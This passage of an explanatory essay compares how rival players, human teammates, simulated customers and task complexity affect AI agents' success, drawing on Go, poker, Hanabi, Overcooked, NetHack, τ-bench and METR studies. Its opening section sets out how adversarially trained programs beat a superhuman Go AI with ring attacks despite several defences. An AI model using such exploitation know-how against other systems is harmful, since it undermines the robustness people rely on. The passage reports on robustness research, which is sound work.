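In December 2022 KataGo's developers changed its training so that a small share of games started from ring positions. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). For the second defence, they trained attacker and defender in turn for nine rounds. For the third, they rebuilt the program around a different type of neural network, which also lost to ring attacks. The table gives the attackers' win rates from both papers. "Visits" are the positions that KataGo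 examines before each move. About 64 are enough for superhuman play, and ten million take over an hour per move.

| Defence | Attack | KataGo's visits | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ring | 4,096 | 97% |
| None | Ring | 10 million | 72% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2023 | Retrained ring | 4,096 | 47% |
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | A new trick involving two sacrificed stones | 512 | 91% |
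| Ring positions in training, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of alternating training | Ninth attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of alternating training | Newly trained ring attacker | 512 | 81% |

The first two defences worked against the attacks used in training. In May 2023 the original attacker won none of 50 games against a patched KataGo. But both defences failed against slight variations of those attacks, which humans find no harder to handle than the original. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only against itself has little incentive to explore unusual positions.

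A program's strength against normal opponents is therefore a poor guide to how it will do against opponents who study it. Their adaptation alone made a superhuman player lose to tactics that a novice could refute. The ring attacker used about 14% as much computing as KataGo's own training, and the patches increased the computing needed for later attacks. KataGo was also frozen during each match, so it could not adapt in return.

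### Rivals with hidden cards

Poker adds hidden information, and a player who always bets the same way with the same hand reveals that hand. Libratus, which Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm built at Carnegie Mellon University, learned to vary its bets through a form of self-play called counterfactual regret minimization. For each decision, the program keeps a running total of how much better each alternative would have done, called its regret, and shifts towards the actions with the highest totals. In two-player poker, the average of these choices approaches the minimax strategy.

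In January 2017 Libratus played 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em against four leading professionals. It won by an average of 0.147 big blinds per hand (the big blind is the larger of the two forced opening bets). The professionals compared notes in the evenings to find weaknesses in its play, while Libratus spent the nights computing better replies to the bet sizes they had been using. The Go attackers later did roughly what the professionals had done, but Libratus started closer to an unexploitable strategy than the Go program did, and it kept improving during the match. Wang and colleagues suggest Libratus's method as a possible defence for Go, but it scales poorly to games with so many positions.

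With three or more players, an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees breaking even, because the other players can together leave one player worse off. Brown and Sandholm's next program, Pluribus, still relied on self-play. In 2019 it played 10,000 hands of poker against five professionals at a time and won 0.048 big blinds per hand. Poker's ban on teaming up probably helped by keeping the six-player game fairly similar to the two-player one.

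### Bargaining with people

In the game Diplomacy, seven players command the armies and fleets of Europe before the First World War. They negotiate in private but don't have to keep their promises, then write down their moves and reveal them all at once. In 2022 Meta entered its program Cicero anonymously in 40 games of an online league, against 82 people. Its average score was more than double theirs, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game.

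Self-play alone would not have been enough here, because a proposal works only if a person understands it and sees some advantage in it. Meta trained Cicero's dialogue on about 40,000 games between people and penalised its planner for straying too far from moves people would make. The result is impressive for a game that depends so heavily on other people's intentions. But the league was anonymous and the games were few, so Cicero's opponents had little chance to learn its habits.

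### Teammates who have never met

Hanabi is a cooperative card game. Players see each other's cards but not their own, and they can help each other only by giving a limited number of hints. The best score is 25, and a team that makes three mistakes gets zero. SPARTA, a 2019 program, averages 24.61 when it plays with a copy of itself, according to *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025).

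Much of that skill consists of private conventions. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, mention Hanabi programs that learned to use the hints "red" or "yellow" to signal that the newest card was safe to play. Copies of a program share this convention because they developed it together, but a human partner thinks the hint is about colour.

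Carroll and colleagues also use two small decision trees to explain why ordinary mistakes do more harm in a team. Against a rival, the program chooses the branch that guarantees it at least 3 points, and it gets 7 when the rival blunders. Self-play trains a program to play as if its partner were as good as itself, so in a team it chooses the branch where good play by both would earn 8 points. When the partner blunders, they get 1, the worst result on the tree.

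To measure the damage, Dizdarević and colleagues trained programs to imitate the players in 101,096 two-player games from the website hanab.live, then improved them through self-play with a penalty for departing from human style. Other programs then played with these stand-ins for people, with the following results.

| Program playing with the human stand-ins | How it learned | Mean score | Median |
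|---|---|---|---|
| The stand-ins themselves | Imitation of 101,096 human games, then self-play | 22.76 | 23 |
| Partner trained on the full data | Practice with an imitator of 101,096 games | 22.59 | 23 |
| Off-belief learning | Self-play designed to prevent private codes | 21.04 | 22 |
| Partner trained on limited data | Practice with an imitator of 1,858 games | 19.41 | 20 |
| Fictitious co-play | Practice with many self-play programs | 14.01 | 16 |
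| Ordinary self-play | Practice with itself | 10.16 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-R1, told the players' conventions | General language model | 9.91 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | General language model | 5.43 | 0 |

The cards and rules are the same in every row, so the fall to 10.16 can't come from task complexity. It also doesn't show that people are inherently unpredictable, because a program with enough records of their play scores almost as well as the stand-ins do with each other. Practice data, another of the confounders, explains much of the gap, because self-play supplies unlimited games but none with human partners. The test would also be hard for a human newcomer to the website, who would have to learn the elaborate shared conventions that everyone in those 101,096 games followed. DeepSeek-R1, a language model from early 2025 and far weaker than today's best, scored zero in at least half of its games.

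### Three onions in a pot

Carroll and colleagues built a much simpler game from the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks share a tiny kitchen and have 400 time steps to serve as many soups as they can. For each soup, they put three onions in a pot, wait 20 steps, put the soup in a dish and serve it for 20 points. Each cook has only six possible actions. The researchers recorded pairs of people playing in five kitchens, about 16 games in each, and used the recordings to train simple programs that imitate human players. They then compared programs that had practised with copies of themselves to one that had practised with an imitator.

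The self-play programs scored very well when paired with themselves. With a second imitator, which none of these programs had trained with, they struggled to match a program that simply copied human play. Another program, which had trained with that imitator, scored far higher alongside it, so human clumsiness cannot explain the whole drop. In one kitchen, the self-play program used only the top pot, so it stood waiting for soup there while its partner filled the bottom one. In another, it played as if everyone would walk round the counter in the same direction, and it kept colliding with people until they gave way.

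The researchers then paired 60 people with the programs. The program trained with an imitator did better than both kinds of self-play in three kitchens and about as well as the better of them in the other two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant but smaller than in simulation, probably because people noticed a program's habits and worked around them. Such adaptation makes a machine look better, as when pedestrians step aside for a robot.

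*PopGen* (2026) shows that a cook trained by self-play can fail completely with a rigid partner. When a scripted partner served soup but never fetched onions, the self-play cook put none in the pot and the kitchen stood idle. With another partner, which filled the pot but never started it, the self-play cook picked up a dish an average of 22 times per game and served nothing. A cook trained with the paper's new method put about five onions in the pot per game when its partner fetched none, but it still served less than one soup per game with the partner that never started the pot.

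### Teaching programs to expect strangers

Most later methods train the program with more varied partners. Fictitious co-play (Strouse and colleagues, 2021) trains many self-play programs from different random starts, keeps half-trained versions to represent weaker players, and then trains one more program to work with all of them. These partners vary in skill but not in preferences. In an example from *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023), tomato soup takes extra moves, so no self-play partner learns to make it, and the program spoils the soup of a person who prefers tomatoes.

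*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) instead trained practice partners to have incompatible habits. In one kitchen, people scored higher on average with the resulting program than with an expert human partner (3.25). In May 2026, *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* reported a method that raised scores with 40 real people and reduced collisions per delivery.

All of these programs had practised in the kitchens where they met their human partners. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) count more than 700 papers on Overcooked with unfamiliar partners, almost all of which keep the kitchen fixed. In a simple game where two agents must meet at one of two goals, they tested every combination of familiar or new partner with familiar or new goal positions. Every method did well when both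 were familiar. Programs trained on a single layout failed when the goals moved. A self-play program trained on many layouts handled moved goals but did worse with a new partner. When both were new, it scored about half as much as the paper's new method, which trains with varied partners on varied layouts.

This is close to the four-way design that a fair test needs, and an unfamiliar place hurt performance at least as much as an unfamiliar partner. However, the experiment varies how unfamiliar the place and partner are, not how complex the place is or how unpredictable the partner is. In a follow-up with 73 people in two Overcooked kitchens, the new method beat five others, even though four of them had trained in those kitchens and it had not. Its program also predicted skilled players' movements better than unskilled players', so some of what looks like human unpredictability may just be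 inexperience.

### An intricate game with nobody else in it

NetHack is a text-based dungeon game for one player, first released in 1987. The player has to fetch an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon, carry it back to the top, and then travel further to offer it to a god. Death is permanent, and the next attempt takes place in a new dungeon. The monsters follow fixed code, so they are more like the cobras at the bridge than the pursuer. The game is hard because it is long and many things in it interact. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that an action in one area can have consequences much later in a distant one, which makes it hard for a program to learn which of its choices mattered. Human players often need years to master the game.

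Programs made slow progress at NetHack. By 2020 only two bots had ever won, one of them by predicting the game's random numbers, according to *Beating the frontier on NetHack* (Ryan, Khan and Wilson, 2026). In 2021 a handwritten bot won an international NetHack contest ahead of the machine-learning entries, but it did not finish the game. When the BALROG benchmark came out in late 2024, the best language model scored about 1.5% on its NetHack scale, which *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) describes as a measure of progress based on games that people had played. Two years earlier, Cicero had reached the top tenth of a Diplomacy league by bargaining with other players.

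On 21 September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won NetHack after 37,140 turns. *An LLM Beat NetHack* (Kenny, 2026) describes this as the first recorded win by a language model. In January, Kenny had watched earlier models struggle even with software he had carefully built to help them. Astra wrote its own software and won on its third attempt. It was helped by being allowed to read the game's source code, and it played a dwarven Valkyrie, one of the easier characters. Ryan and colleagues describe the wins so far by bots and language models as narrow and dependent on luck.

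Better memory seems to be part of the explanation. *PRO-LONG* (2026) found that a coding agent played NetHack significantly better when it could search a log of its own past. Agents have recently made the same jump in other solitary games. *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* (Chen, 2026) reported that the best models were winning over 90% of games at the easiest setting of this single-player card game, up from barely being able to win a few months earlier. At the hardest setting they still won no more than 20%.

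Ryan and colleagues at the software-testing company Antithesis also won with a tool that explores many possible continuations of the same dungeon until one leads to victory. It finds a winning path within five minutes in nearly 80% of dungeons. The tool can restart a dungeon from exactly the same point any number of times. This isn't possible in a game with people, such as Diplomacy, because a player who has been betrayed will remember it.

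### Which ordering the games support

The order in which programs mastered these games doesn't show whether unpredictable people or complex tasks are harder for AI agents. Programs mastered chess, Go and poker, which all involve human rivals, well before a language model won NetHack, which involves no other people. But programs have also struggled to cooperate with strangers, even in a kitchen game with six actions and one recipe. Dates are weak evidence, though, because researchers had worked on chess since about 1950 and only began serious work on NetHack around 2020. The standards also differ, since Deep Blue had to beat a champion, while Astra had to win once at a game that most people never finish.

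Comparisons within a single game are more reliable, and they suggest that the number of people matters less than whether the program could practise beforehand for what it would face. On this evidence, ordinary rivals are the easiest case, because self-play prepares a program well for them. Unfamiliar teammates are harder because self-play prepares it badly for them, and an opponent who studies a program that has stopped learning can beat it even if its play is superhuman. NetHack also allowed unlimited practice, but the reward came so late that programs learned little. A very complex task can delay success as long as any of these rivals or teammates can.

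The ordering applies only to difficulty, because losing a game of Go harms nobody. It also comes from games whose rules, goals and legal moves are all known. ARC-AGI-3, a set of solitary games whose rules and goals the player has to discover, gives some idea of what happens without that knowledge. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it in September 2026, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Tom's Hardware reported that in Minecraft, which is much more open-ended, the same model got further than any other AI system in a 141-hour test but spent several hours farming potatoes after a monster blew it up.

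Games also select for people who want to play. Carroll and colleagues left 41 games out of their main analysis. Some were incomplete or had an idle player, but in many the person mostly watched the program or got in its way, apparently to see what would make it fail. When those games were included, the advantage of the program trained with an imitator over ordinary self-play fell just short of statistical significance. A delivery robot in a town square would also have to deal with people who watch it or get in its way.

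## Experiments that put a person into an AI agent's task

In customer service, researchers can test how much a person affects the difficulty of an agent's task. They can give an agent the same fault to repair with or without a customer, or swap one customer for another, and compare the results. Go doesn't allow the first comparison, because it can't be played without an opponent.

### One phone repair, done twice

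τ-bench, which the customer-service company Sierra launched in June 2024, tests agents on requests to an airline and an online shop. The agent follows a written company policy and uses software tools to look up and change records. The customer is a simulated user, a language model playing a part, and can only talk. Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, added a telephone company whose customers have to do some of the work. The agent can reach the company's records, but only the customer can see and operate the phone, so the test has the form of a Dec-POMDP. At the end a program checks whether the phone works.

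In one repair, a customer called John Smith has had no service for several hours because his phone is in airplane mode and its SIM card has come loose. The agent uses his phone number to find his account, then asks whether airplane mode is on and whether he can see any signal bars. He opens the phone's status screen, which lists airplane mode as on and the SIM card as invalid, but he reports only what the agent asked about. The agent has him turn airplane mode off, but there is still no signal. It then asks about the SIM card, learns that the phone does not recognise it, and has him take it out and put it back, which restores the signal.

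The agent can also do this repair without a customer. It starts from a written ticket that summarises the problem, and it has every tool, including those that operate the phone. It looks up the account, two of the phone lines and the device, then reads the status screen itself and sees both faults at once. It turns airplane mode off, checks the SIM card, reseats it and stops.

Both attempts succeeded. But with the customer, each side had to send seven messages, and the agent had to ask a second question to learn something already on the customer's screen.

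### What the customer cost

Barres and colleagues built 114 repairs by combining two to nine simple faults, and ran each repair four times. They compared three conditions to find out where agents failed.

| Condition | Who operates the phone | Who works out the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Default | The simulated customer | The agent |
| No-User | The agent | The agent |
| Oracle Plan | The simulated customer | Nobody, because the agent receives the full list of actions |

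When a customer had to operate the phone, the success rate fell by 18 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and by 25 for o4-mini, two OpenAI models from April 2025. GPT-4.1 solved 34% of the repairs with the customer, so it must have solved about 52% alone. It therefore failed about 48 of every 100 repairs when working alone, and another 18 when the customer was involved.

In the Oracle Plan condition, the agent is given the plan and only has to get the actions carried out, some by itself and some by the customer. Both models did better than in the Default condition, and o4-mini gained more, so some of the failures with a customer present happened because the agent didn't know the repair. A more detailed policy document, with a workflow for each kind of fault, helped slightly in the Default and No-User conditions. It made results worse when the agent already had the plan, possibly because the two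 sets of instructions confused it.

The drops of 18 and 25 points don't measure the effect of the customer alone. The No-User agent gets a ticket that states the problem and what counts as success, while the Default agent has to find these out by asking. The No-User agent also reads the phone's output directly, while the Default agent gets the customer's paraphrase. The repair is also longer with a customer, which by itself makes failure more likely.

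The simulated customer also makes mistakes. Reviewers read 50 telecom conversations in which GPT-4.1 played both the agent and the customer. In three of them (6%), the customer did something that made the repair impossible. These errors could explain up to a third of GPT-4.1's drop.

This customer is easy to deal with in most respects, because it operates the phone only when the agent asks, does one thing at a time, and never learns the agent's habits. Some simulated customers were assigned a character, and agents tended to do better with a patient 41-year-old office administrator than with a 64-year-old retired librarian who gets flustered and fears losing her photos. But they did no better, and sometimes worse, when the customer had no assigned character. The experiment therefore mostly measures how much worse agents do when the information and the controls are split between two parties,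 and it provides little evidence about wilful or adaptive people.

### Longer repairs

Success also fell as repairs needed more actions. With the customer present, it was close to zero beyond seven actions. Without the customer, it was higher at every length, but the gap shrank from 30 or 40 percentage points on short repairs to less than 20 on long ones. Even working alone, an agent therefore solved fewer than about one in five of the longest repairs. Barres and colleagues conclude that communication is not the only bottleneck.

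The gap would shrink even if the customer did equal damage at every step, so the shrinking is not good evidence that people matter less in complex jobs. It could happen, for example, if an agent got each action right 85% of the time alone and 65% of the time through a customer, and one mistake ruined the repair.

| Actions needed | Success alone | Success with customer | Gap in points | Times likelier to succeed alone |
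|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 72% | 42% | 30 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 52% | 18% | 34 | 2.9 |
| 8 | 27% | 3% | 24 | 8.6 |
| 10 | 20% | 1% | 18 | 15 |

These invented figures roughly reproduce the pattern in the experiment. The customer's effect seems smaller in long repairs when measured in points, but it is far larger as a ratio. The gap in points has to shrink eventually because success can't fall below zero. So the result shows that length alone can make an agent fail, but not whether length makes the customer's effect better or worse.

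The longer repairs also had more steps that depended on one another, so length isn't a pure measure of complexity here either. Fixing a lost phone signal took 2.3 actions on average, while fixing a fault with picture messages took 6.0 and often required the agent to find and fix a signal or data problem first.

### A year later

The simulated customer's effect on scores in this test has since almost disappeared. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (December 2025) reported 98.7% on the telecom repairs with the customer present. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) reported 99.25%, averaged over five trials, and listed 98.0% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. At 99%, removing the customer could add at most one point.

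Part of the rise may come from preparation for the test. OpenAI added a short, generally helpful instruction to the agent's prompt for the telecom repairs. The tasks have been public since 2025, so newer models may have been trained on them, and Anthropic says removing test material from its training data is "not an exact science". Even so, the best result has risen from about 50% in the original paper to 98% or more at several companies. Guiding a cooperative customer through a phone repair is no longer the weakness it was for models in early 2025.

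Scores on the other τ²-bench jobs are lower. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 91.89% on the online shop. OpenAI left out the airline because of poor answer keys, and Anthropic left it out because of loopholes in the airline's policy. On OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench* page, the best airline score on 20 November 2026 was 80.0%, by the year-old GPT-5.1. OpenRouter runs the test to compare the companies that host models, not to find the highest possible score. According to Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)*, 24 of the 50 airline tasks in the first τ-bench have known faults, such as wrong answers in the key or policies that contradict themselves. An agent marked wrong on 20% of such tasks may have been right on some of them.

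### A similar customer and 698 documents

*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) kept a simulated customer but moved the agent to an invented bank with 698 internal documents, about 195,000 tokens (words or parts of words). The documents describe accounts, cards and procedures. Only these documents mention 51 of the agent's tools, so the agent can't use one of these tools until it has found the right page. The 97 tasks require an average of 18.6 documents and 9.5 tool calls each. If cooperative customers were the main obstacle, agents that handle them well on the phone should also handle them well at this bank.

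GPT-5.2, which had just scored 98.7% on phone repairs, solved 25.5% of the bank tasks in March 2026, and no other model did better. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 24.7%. When the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.5 exactly the documents that each task required, its score rose to 39.7%, the highest of any model. Finding the right documents was therefore a large part of the problem, but the agent still failed most tasks when it already had them.

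Another of their tests comes closer to changing complexity alone. It put the whole document collection into GPT-5.2's prompt instead of only the relevant documents. The customers were the same and the agent still had everything it needed, but its score fell from 33% to about 12%. Several hundred irrelevant documents thus lowered the score by about 21 points, much the same as adding a customer to the phone repairs did. The match is partly a coincidence, since a smaller collection would have lowered the score less and a ruder customer might have lowered it more. But the test does show that making a task more complex, with the same customers, can lower an agent's score as much as adding a second party.

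The failures also show how the two causes mix. Shi and colleagues used language models to sort them into types.

- About 14.5% involved products that affect one another. For example, agents recommended a savings account with an advertised bonus when another account paid more without it.
- About 5% involved doing things in the wrong order. The bank automatically rejects a higher credit limit while a dispute is open, and many agents simply followed the order in which the customer had asked.
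- About 4% involved believing the customer. One customer says that the bank has approved all his disputes, and many agents credit the money without checking.
- About 23% involved poor searching or unjustified guesses. A customer asks which account has the best referral bonus, and the agent assumes that she means credit cards.

Only the misplaced trust clearly requires another person. The guesses are harder to classify, because the agent could have asked the customer what she meant or searched more widely. Mistakes by the simulated customer explain little of the failure, since reviewers found serious ones in only 4 of 194 conversations. But the study had no condition without a customer, so we can't tell how many of the failures where the agent had the right documents would have been avoided without one.

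All these failures score zero, whether the agent pays out money on a false claim or gives up and changes nothing. The test therefore measures difficulty but reveals little about safety risk.

Progress on the bank tasks has been slower than on phone repairs. A later update on Sierra's website, *τ-knowledge*, put GPT-5.5 at 37.4%. The share of tasks that the leading agent got right in all four attempts had risen from 9.3% to 20.6%. On 1 December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* ranked Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max first with 51.3% and Grok 4.6 second with 50.7%. Artificial Analysis runs the test itself, so its scores may not be strictly comparable with the earlier ones. Still, the best agents fail about half of these tasks nine months after the test appeared, and about a year after they could do almost all the phone repairs.

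According to Sierra, weak agents search the bank's documents once at the start and work with whatever they find, while stronger agents search again when the customer says something new. If the customer reveals a medical emergency, for example, they search again because the bank may have a special procedure for it. GPT-5.5 made 9.1 searches per task, compared with 19.4 for GPT-5.2, because it searched for the right thing sooner. A surprising customer is harder to handle at a bank with hundreds of procedures than at one with three, so some of the difficulty comes from combining an unpredictable person with a complex task.

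### Real customers

All of these customers were language models. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had people play the customers in 165 of the original τ-bench airline and shop tasks. The 451 participants were adults in the United States, recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Three people did each task, for a total of 495 conversations. In separate runs, 31 language models played the same customers. GPT-5.2 was the agent throughout, with the same tools and policies, so only the customer changed.

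The agent succeeded in 63.6% of the conversations with people. It did better when most of the general-purpose language models played the user, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable one. This 14-point difference is the largest the study found, not the typical one. Success rates were lower than with people when the user was played by any of four models trained specifically to imitate users. Zhou and colleagues think this was because those models followed the role-play instructions poorly, not because they were more lifelike.

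People playing the customer wrote shorter messages and volunteered less information than GPT-4o did in the same role. Of the people's messages, 29% had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o used a polite word such as "please" or "thanks" in 49% of its messages, and people did in about 15%. In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. When asked for identification, the human player gave only a name and postcode, and needed eight turns to finish the task. GPT-4o gave the same details in full sentences, added that it didn't remember the order number, confirmed the exact item and the refund method together, and finished in three turns.

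People also reacted to the agent's mistakes differently from the simulated customer. In an airline task, the agent pulled up the wrong booking. The person pointed this out, and did so again when the agent continued. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, apologised and told the agent to add three bags to the booking, even though the agent had just said it was for a different route.

Zhou and colleagues call the simulated customers an "easy mode", and their counts make this plausible but don't prove which of the customers' habits affects the agent's success. Finding out would require changing one habit at a time. In a simpler first attempt on 50 of the tasks, the researchers told GPT-5-mini, which played the customer, to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express doubt and push back after errors. It became less polite, as intended, but hedged too much and showed no more emotion than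 before. Its overall resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on their 100-point scale.

Their doubts about the scoring are more serious. The standard τ-bench score compares the final database with an expected one and gives 1 or 0. But the people playing the customers judged that the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the 180 conversations that scored 0, and that it had failed or only partly succeeded in 33% of the 315 that scored 1. Using their verdicts instead would turn about 127 failures into successes and about 104 successes into failures or partial successes, for a success rate of roughly 68% across all 495 conversations. That is close to the 63.6% under the standard score, largely because the disagreements cancel out.

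Neither the customer's judgment nor the database check is clearly the right measure of success. A customer can't see the database and may be satisfied with the wrong refund. The database check gives full marks to an agent that correctly refuses a forbidden request, which the customer may well consider a failure. It also rejects solutions that work but differ from the expected one. Because the tasks and scoring were the same for human and simulated customers, these faults affect the comparison between them less than they affect either success rate alone. They could still distort the comparison if people more often reach an unexpected but acceptable outcome.

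The participants were milder than real customers in some ways. They were acting, so nobody stood to lose a holiday or a refund. The 451 people held 495 conversations, so most took part only once and had no chance to learn the agent's weaknesses. The researchers also used a language model to discard conversations in which a participant had played the part badly, which may have removed some of the most erratic customers. The experiment therefore shows how people differ and what they leave unsaid, but not how they adapt over weeks of dealing with the same agent.

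Many real customers phone instead of typing. In Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, agents that handled τ-bench tasks by voice solved between 31% and 51% of them with clear audio and a caller who never interrupted. With background noise, accents, a bad line and interruptions, they solved between 26% and 38%. Text agents that don't reason at length before answering solved about 54%. The voice agents failed most often at the identity check, where one misheard letter in a name or email address made the rest of the task fail. Such errors come from the line as much as from the caller, and the test can't separate the two because it changed the sound and the interruptions together.

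### Requests that arrive in pieces

People rarely state everything they want in their first message. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) isolates this habit by taking tasks from standard tests, such as writing a function, querying a database or solving an arithmetic problem, and splitting each set of instructions into pieces. In one task, a boy makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, but two melt every 15 minutes. The simulated user first asks only how long it will be before the boy is ready, then reveals the other facts, at most one per message.

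A hasty assistant, told that someone makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, answers three hours. It then learns that eight melt each hour, which leaves a gain of only 12 an hour, so the right answer is five hours. An assistant that holds on to its earlier working may never correct its answer.

Laban and colleagues compared three ways of giving the same information: the original instruction in one message, the pieces as a bulleted list in one message, and the pieces spread over a conversation. The list tests whether the rewording itself lowers performance. If a model does well with the list but badly in conversation, the conversation must be the cause. They tested 15 models on six kinds of task in more than 200,000 simulated conversations. According to the paper's introduction, average performance fell from 90% with the whole instruction to 65% in conversation, while the abstract gives an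 average drop of 39%. Performance fell even in conversations of only two turns.

The models also had more chances in conversation, because they could answer after every message and needed only one correct answer. They wasted these chances by guessing at missing details, proposing full solutions too early and then building on their own wrong answers. Their best attempts were only slightly worse in conversation, but the gap between their best and worst attempts grew much larger.

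This is strong evidence that interaction can make a task harder even when its content stays the same. However, the simulated user is fairly predictable, since it tells the truth, never changes its mind and always provides all the information eventually. A slow sensor that reported one fact at a time might cause the same trouble. The models did worse because they had to act before they had all the facts, a problem of hidden information that people cause very often. Laban and colleagues expect real conversations to be worse, because real users wander off the subject and sometimes never mention the missing fact.

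Unlike the phone repairs, this weakness has persisted. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (September 2026) reported that all five models it tested still did worse when instructions came in pieces. The losses were largest on database queries and tasks that call software tools. The models that did best with complete instructions were not always the ones that lost least. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found a similar drop on questions that require combining several facts, whether or not the model could search documents for the answer. The best model, 5.6 Luna, lost an average of 5.4 points on F1, a 100-point measure of how closely an answer matches the correct one. That loss is much smaller than in 2025, but the tasks and the measure are different, so it is only weak evidence that the problem is shrinking.

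### Partners who make the job easier

How much harder a person makes the task depends on how that person behaves. GPT-5.2's success on the same airline and shop tasks was 14 points higher with the most favourable simulated customer than with real people, which suggests that a customer who volunteers the right details can make the agent's job considerably easier. A company could get some of that benefit by making the setting slightly more structured, for example with a form that asks for the order number and the reason for the return before the conversation starts.

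The customer can also know things that the agent can't find by searching. When the bank's customer asks about the best referral bonus, only she knows which kind of account she has in mind, and the agent could find out with one short question. The phone's owner can do physical repairs that the agent can't. The No-User condition shows how well an agent could do if it controlled the whole phone, but a telephone company can't push a loose SIM card back in from its call centre. Without the customer's help, it would realistically have to send a technician.

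A person may help an agent most by noticing its mistakes. In the six-step purchase, where each step goes right 90% of the time, the agent succeeds 53% of the time. If a customer catches and corrects half of the mistakes, each step goes right 95% of the time and success rises to 74%. If talking to the customer also adds three exchanges, each as reliable as the corrected steps, success is 63%, still higher than without the customer.

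The person in the airline task who insisted that the agent had the wrong reservation was doing this kind of checking. By the study's measures, she was a more difficult customer than GPT-4o, which played the customer and agreed to add three bags to someone else's flight to Dallas.

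## Which features of a task predict AI failure

The experiments with customers changed one feature of one job. Researchers can also rate tasks from many jobs on several features and check which ratings correlate with failure. These comparisons cover far more kinds of work, but researchers don't assign the features at random, so confounders are harder to rule out.

### How long a skilled person needs

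The best-known comparison ranks tasks by how long they take people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) uses 170 tasks assembled for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. One of the shortest, which takes about three seconds, is to pick the shell script out of four file names. Another, which takes 56 minutes, is to infer from examples how to convert data from one format to another and write a program that does it. The longest take up to 30 hours. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of skilled professionals' times on successful attempts.

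A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Kwa and colleagues find it by fitting a curve to each model's results:

P(success) = σ(β · (log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns any number into a probability. When β is 0.6, roughly the average for these tasks, a model with a two-hour horizon succeeds on 77% of half-hour tasks, 65% of one-hour tasks and 23% of eight-hour tasks. The horizon measures how hard a task the model can do. Models usually finish tasks much faster than people.

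A task's length predicts failure well. Its logarithm accounts for about 80% of the variation in average success between tasks. OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of about 110 minutes in 2025, and the best models' horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By May 2026 the best models were close to the limit of what the test could measure, and METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

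Something besides task length also affects whether an AI agent succeeds. GPT-5's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds about half the time, was about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR found that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If length alone decided the outcome, nearly all of these tasks should have had mixed results.

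A task's length also depends on who is timed. When METR had outside contractors fix problems in one of its own programs, they took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained it. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. Much of a task's measured length can therefore be time spent learning an unfamiliar project. This is still task complexity, since it comes from hidden facts and not from other people's choices, but it wouldn't be captured by counting steps.

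### Sixteen kinds of mess

Kwa and colleagues looked for other predictors by rating their longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors. They chose factors they expected to be common in real work and to give models trouble. Each factor is present or absent, so a task can score from 0 to 16. The factors fall roughly into five groups.

| Subject | Factors |
|---|---|
| Other agents and outside events | Real-time coordination; opponents who exploit mistakes; a changing environment; effects whose cause is hard to identify |
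| Checking the result | No fully automatic scoring; unclear scoring rules; no way to check an answer along the way; unwritten requirements |
| Costly mistakes | A limited resource; errors that cannot be undone; no easy way to start again |
| Unfamiliarity | Information to seek out; a novel situation |
| Other | A real-life source; a need for the agent to modify itself; a need for it to improve itself |

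Each extra messiness factor was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower than expected from the task's length. A task with six factors would have a success rate about 24 points below that of an equally long task with three. Messiness accounted for about a quarter of the variation that length did not explain (R² = 0.25). In the τ²-bench phone repairs, the two models' success rates fell by 18 and 25 points when a customer was involved, as much as with two or three extra messiness factors, though the tasks and models were different.

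The total score can't show how much of this effect comes from other people, because it weights every factor equally. A task could score eight without involving anyone else. Even real-time coordination doesn't require another person, since running several computer processes at once also counts. The score includes as many factors about checking the result as about other agents and outside events, so it also mixes the effect of other people with the main rival explanation, how easily the result can be checked.

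The tasks also covered a narrow range, averaging 3.2 and never scoring above 8, whereas Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Applying the 8-point figure to such work extrapolates well beyond the data. Kwa and colleagues also warn that they selected the factors "somewhat adversarially" against the models of the time, which probably exaggerates the effect and makes it a poor guide to later models.

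Models succeeded less often on messier tasks, but they improved on them about as fast as on cleaner ones. On tasks that take people less than an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points in both groups between January 2023 and May 2025.

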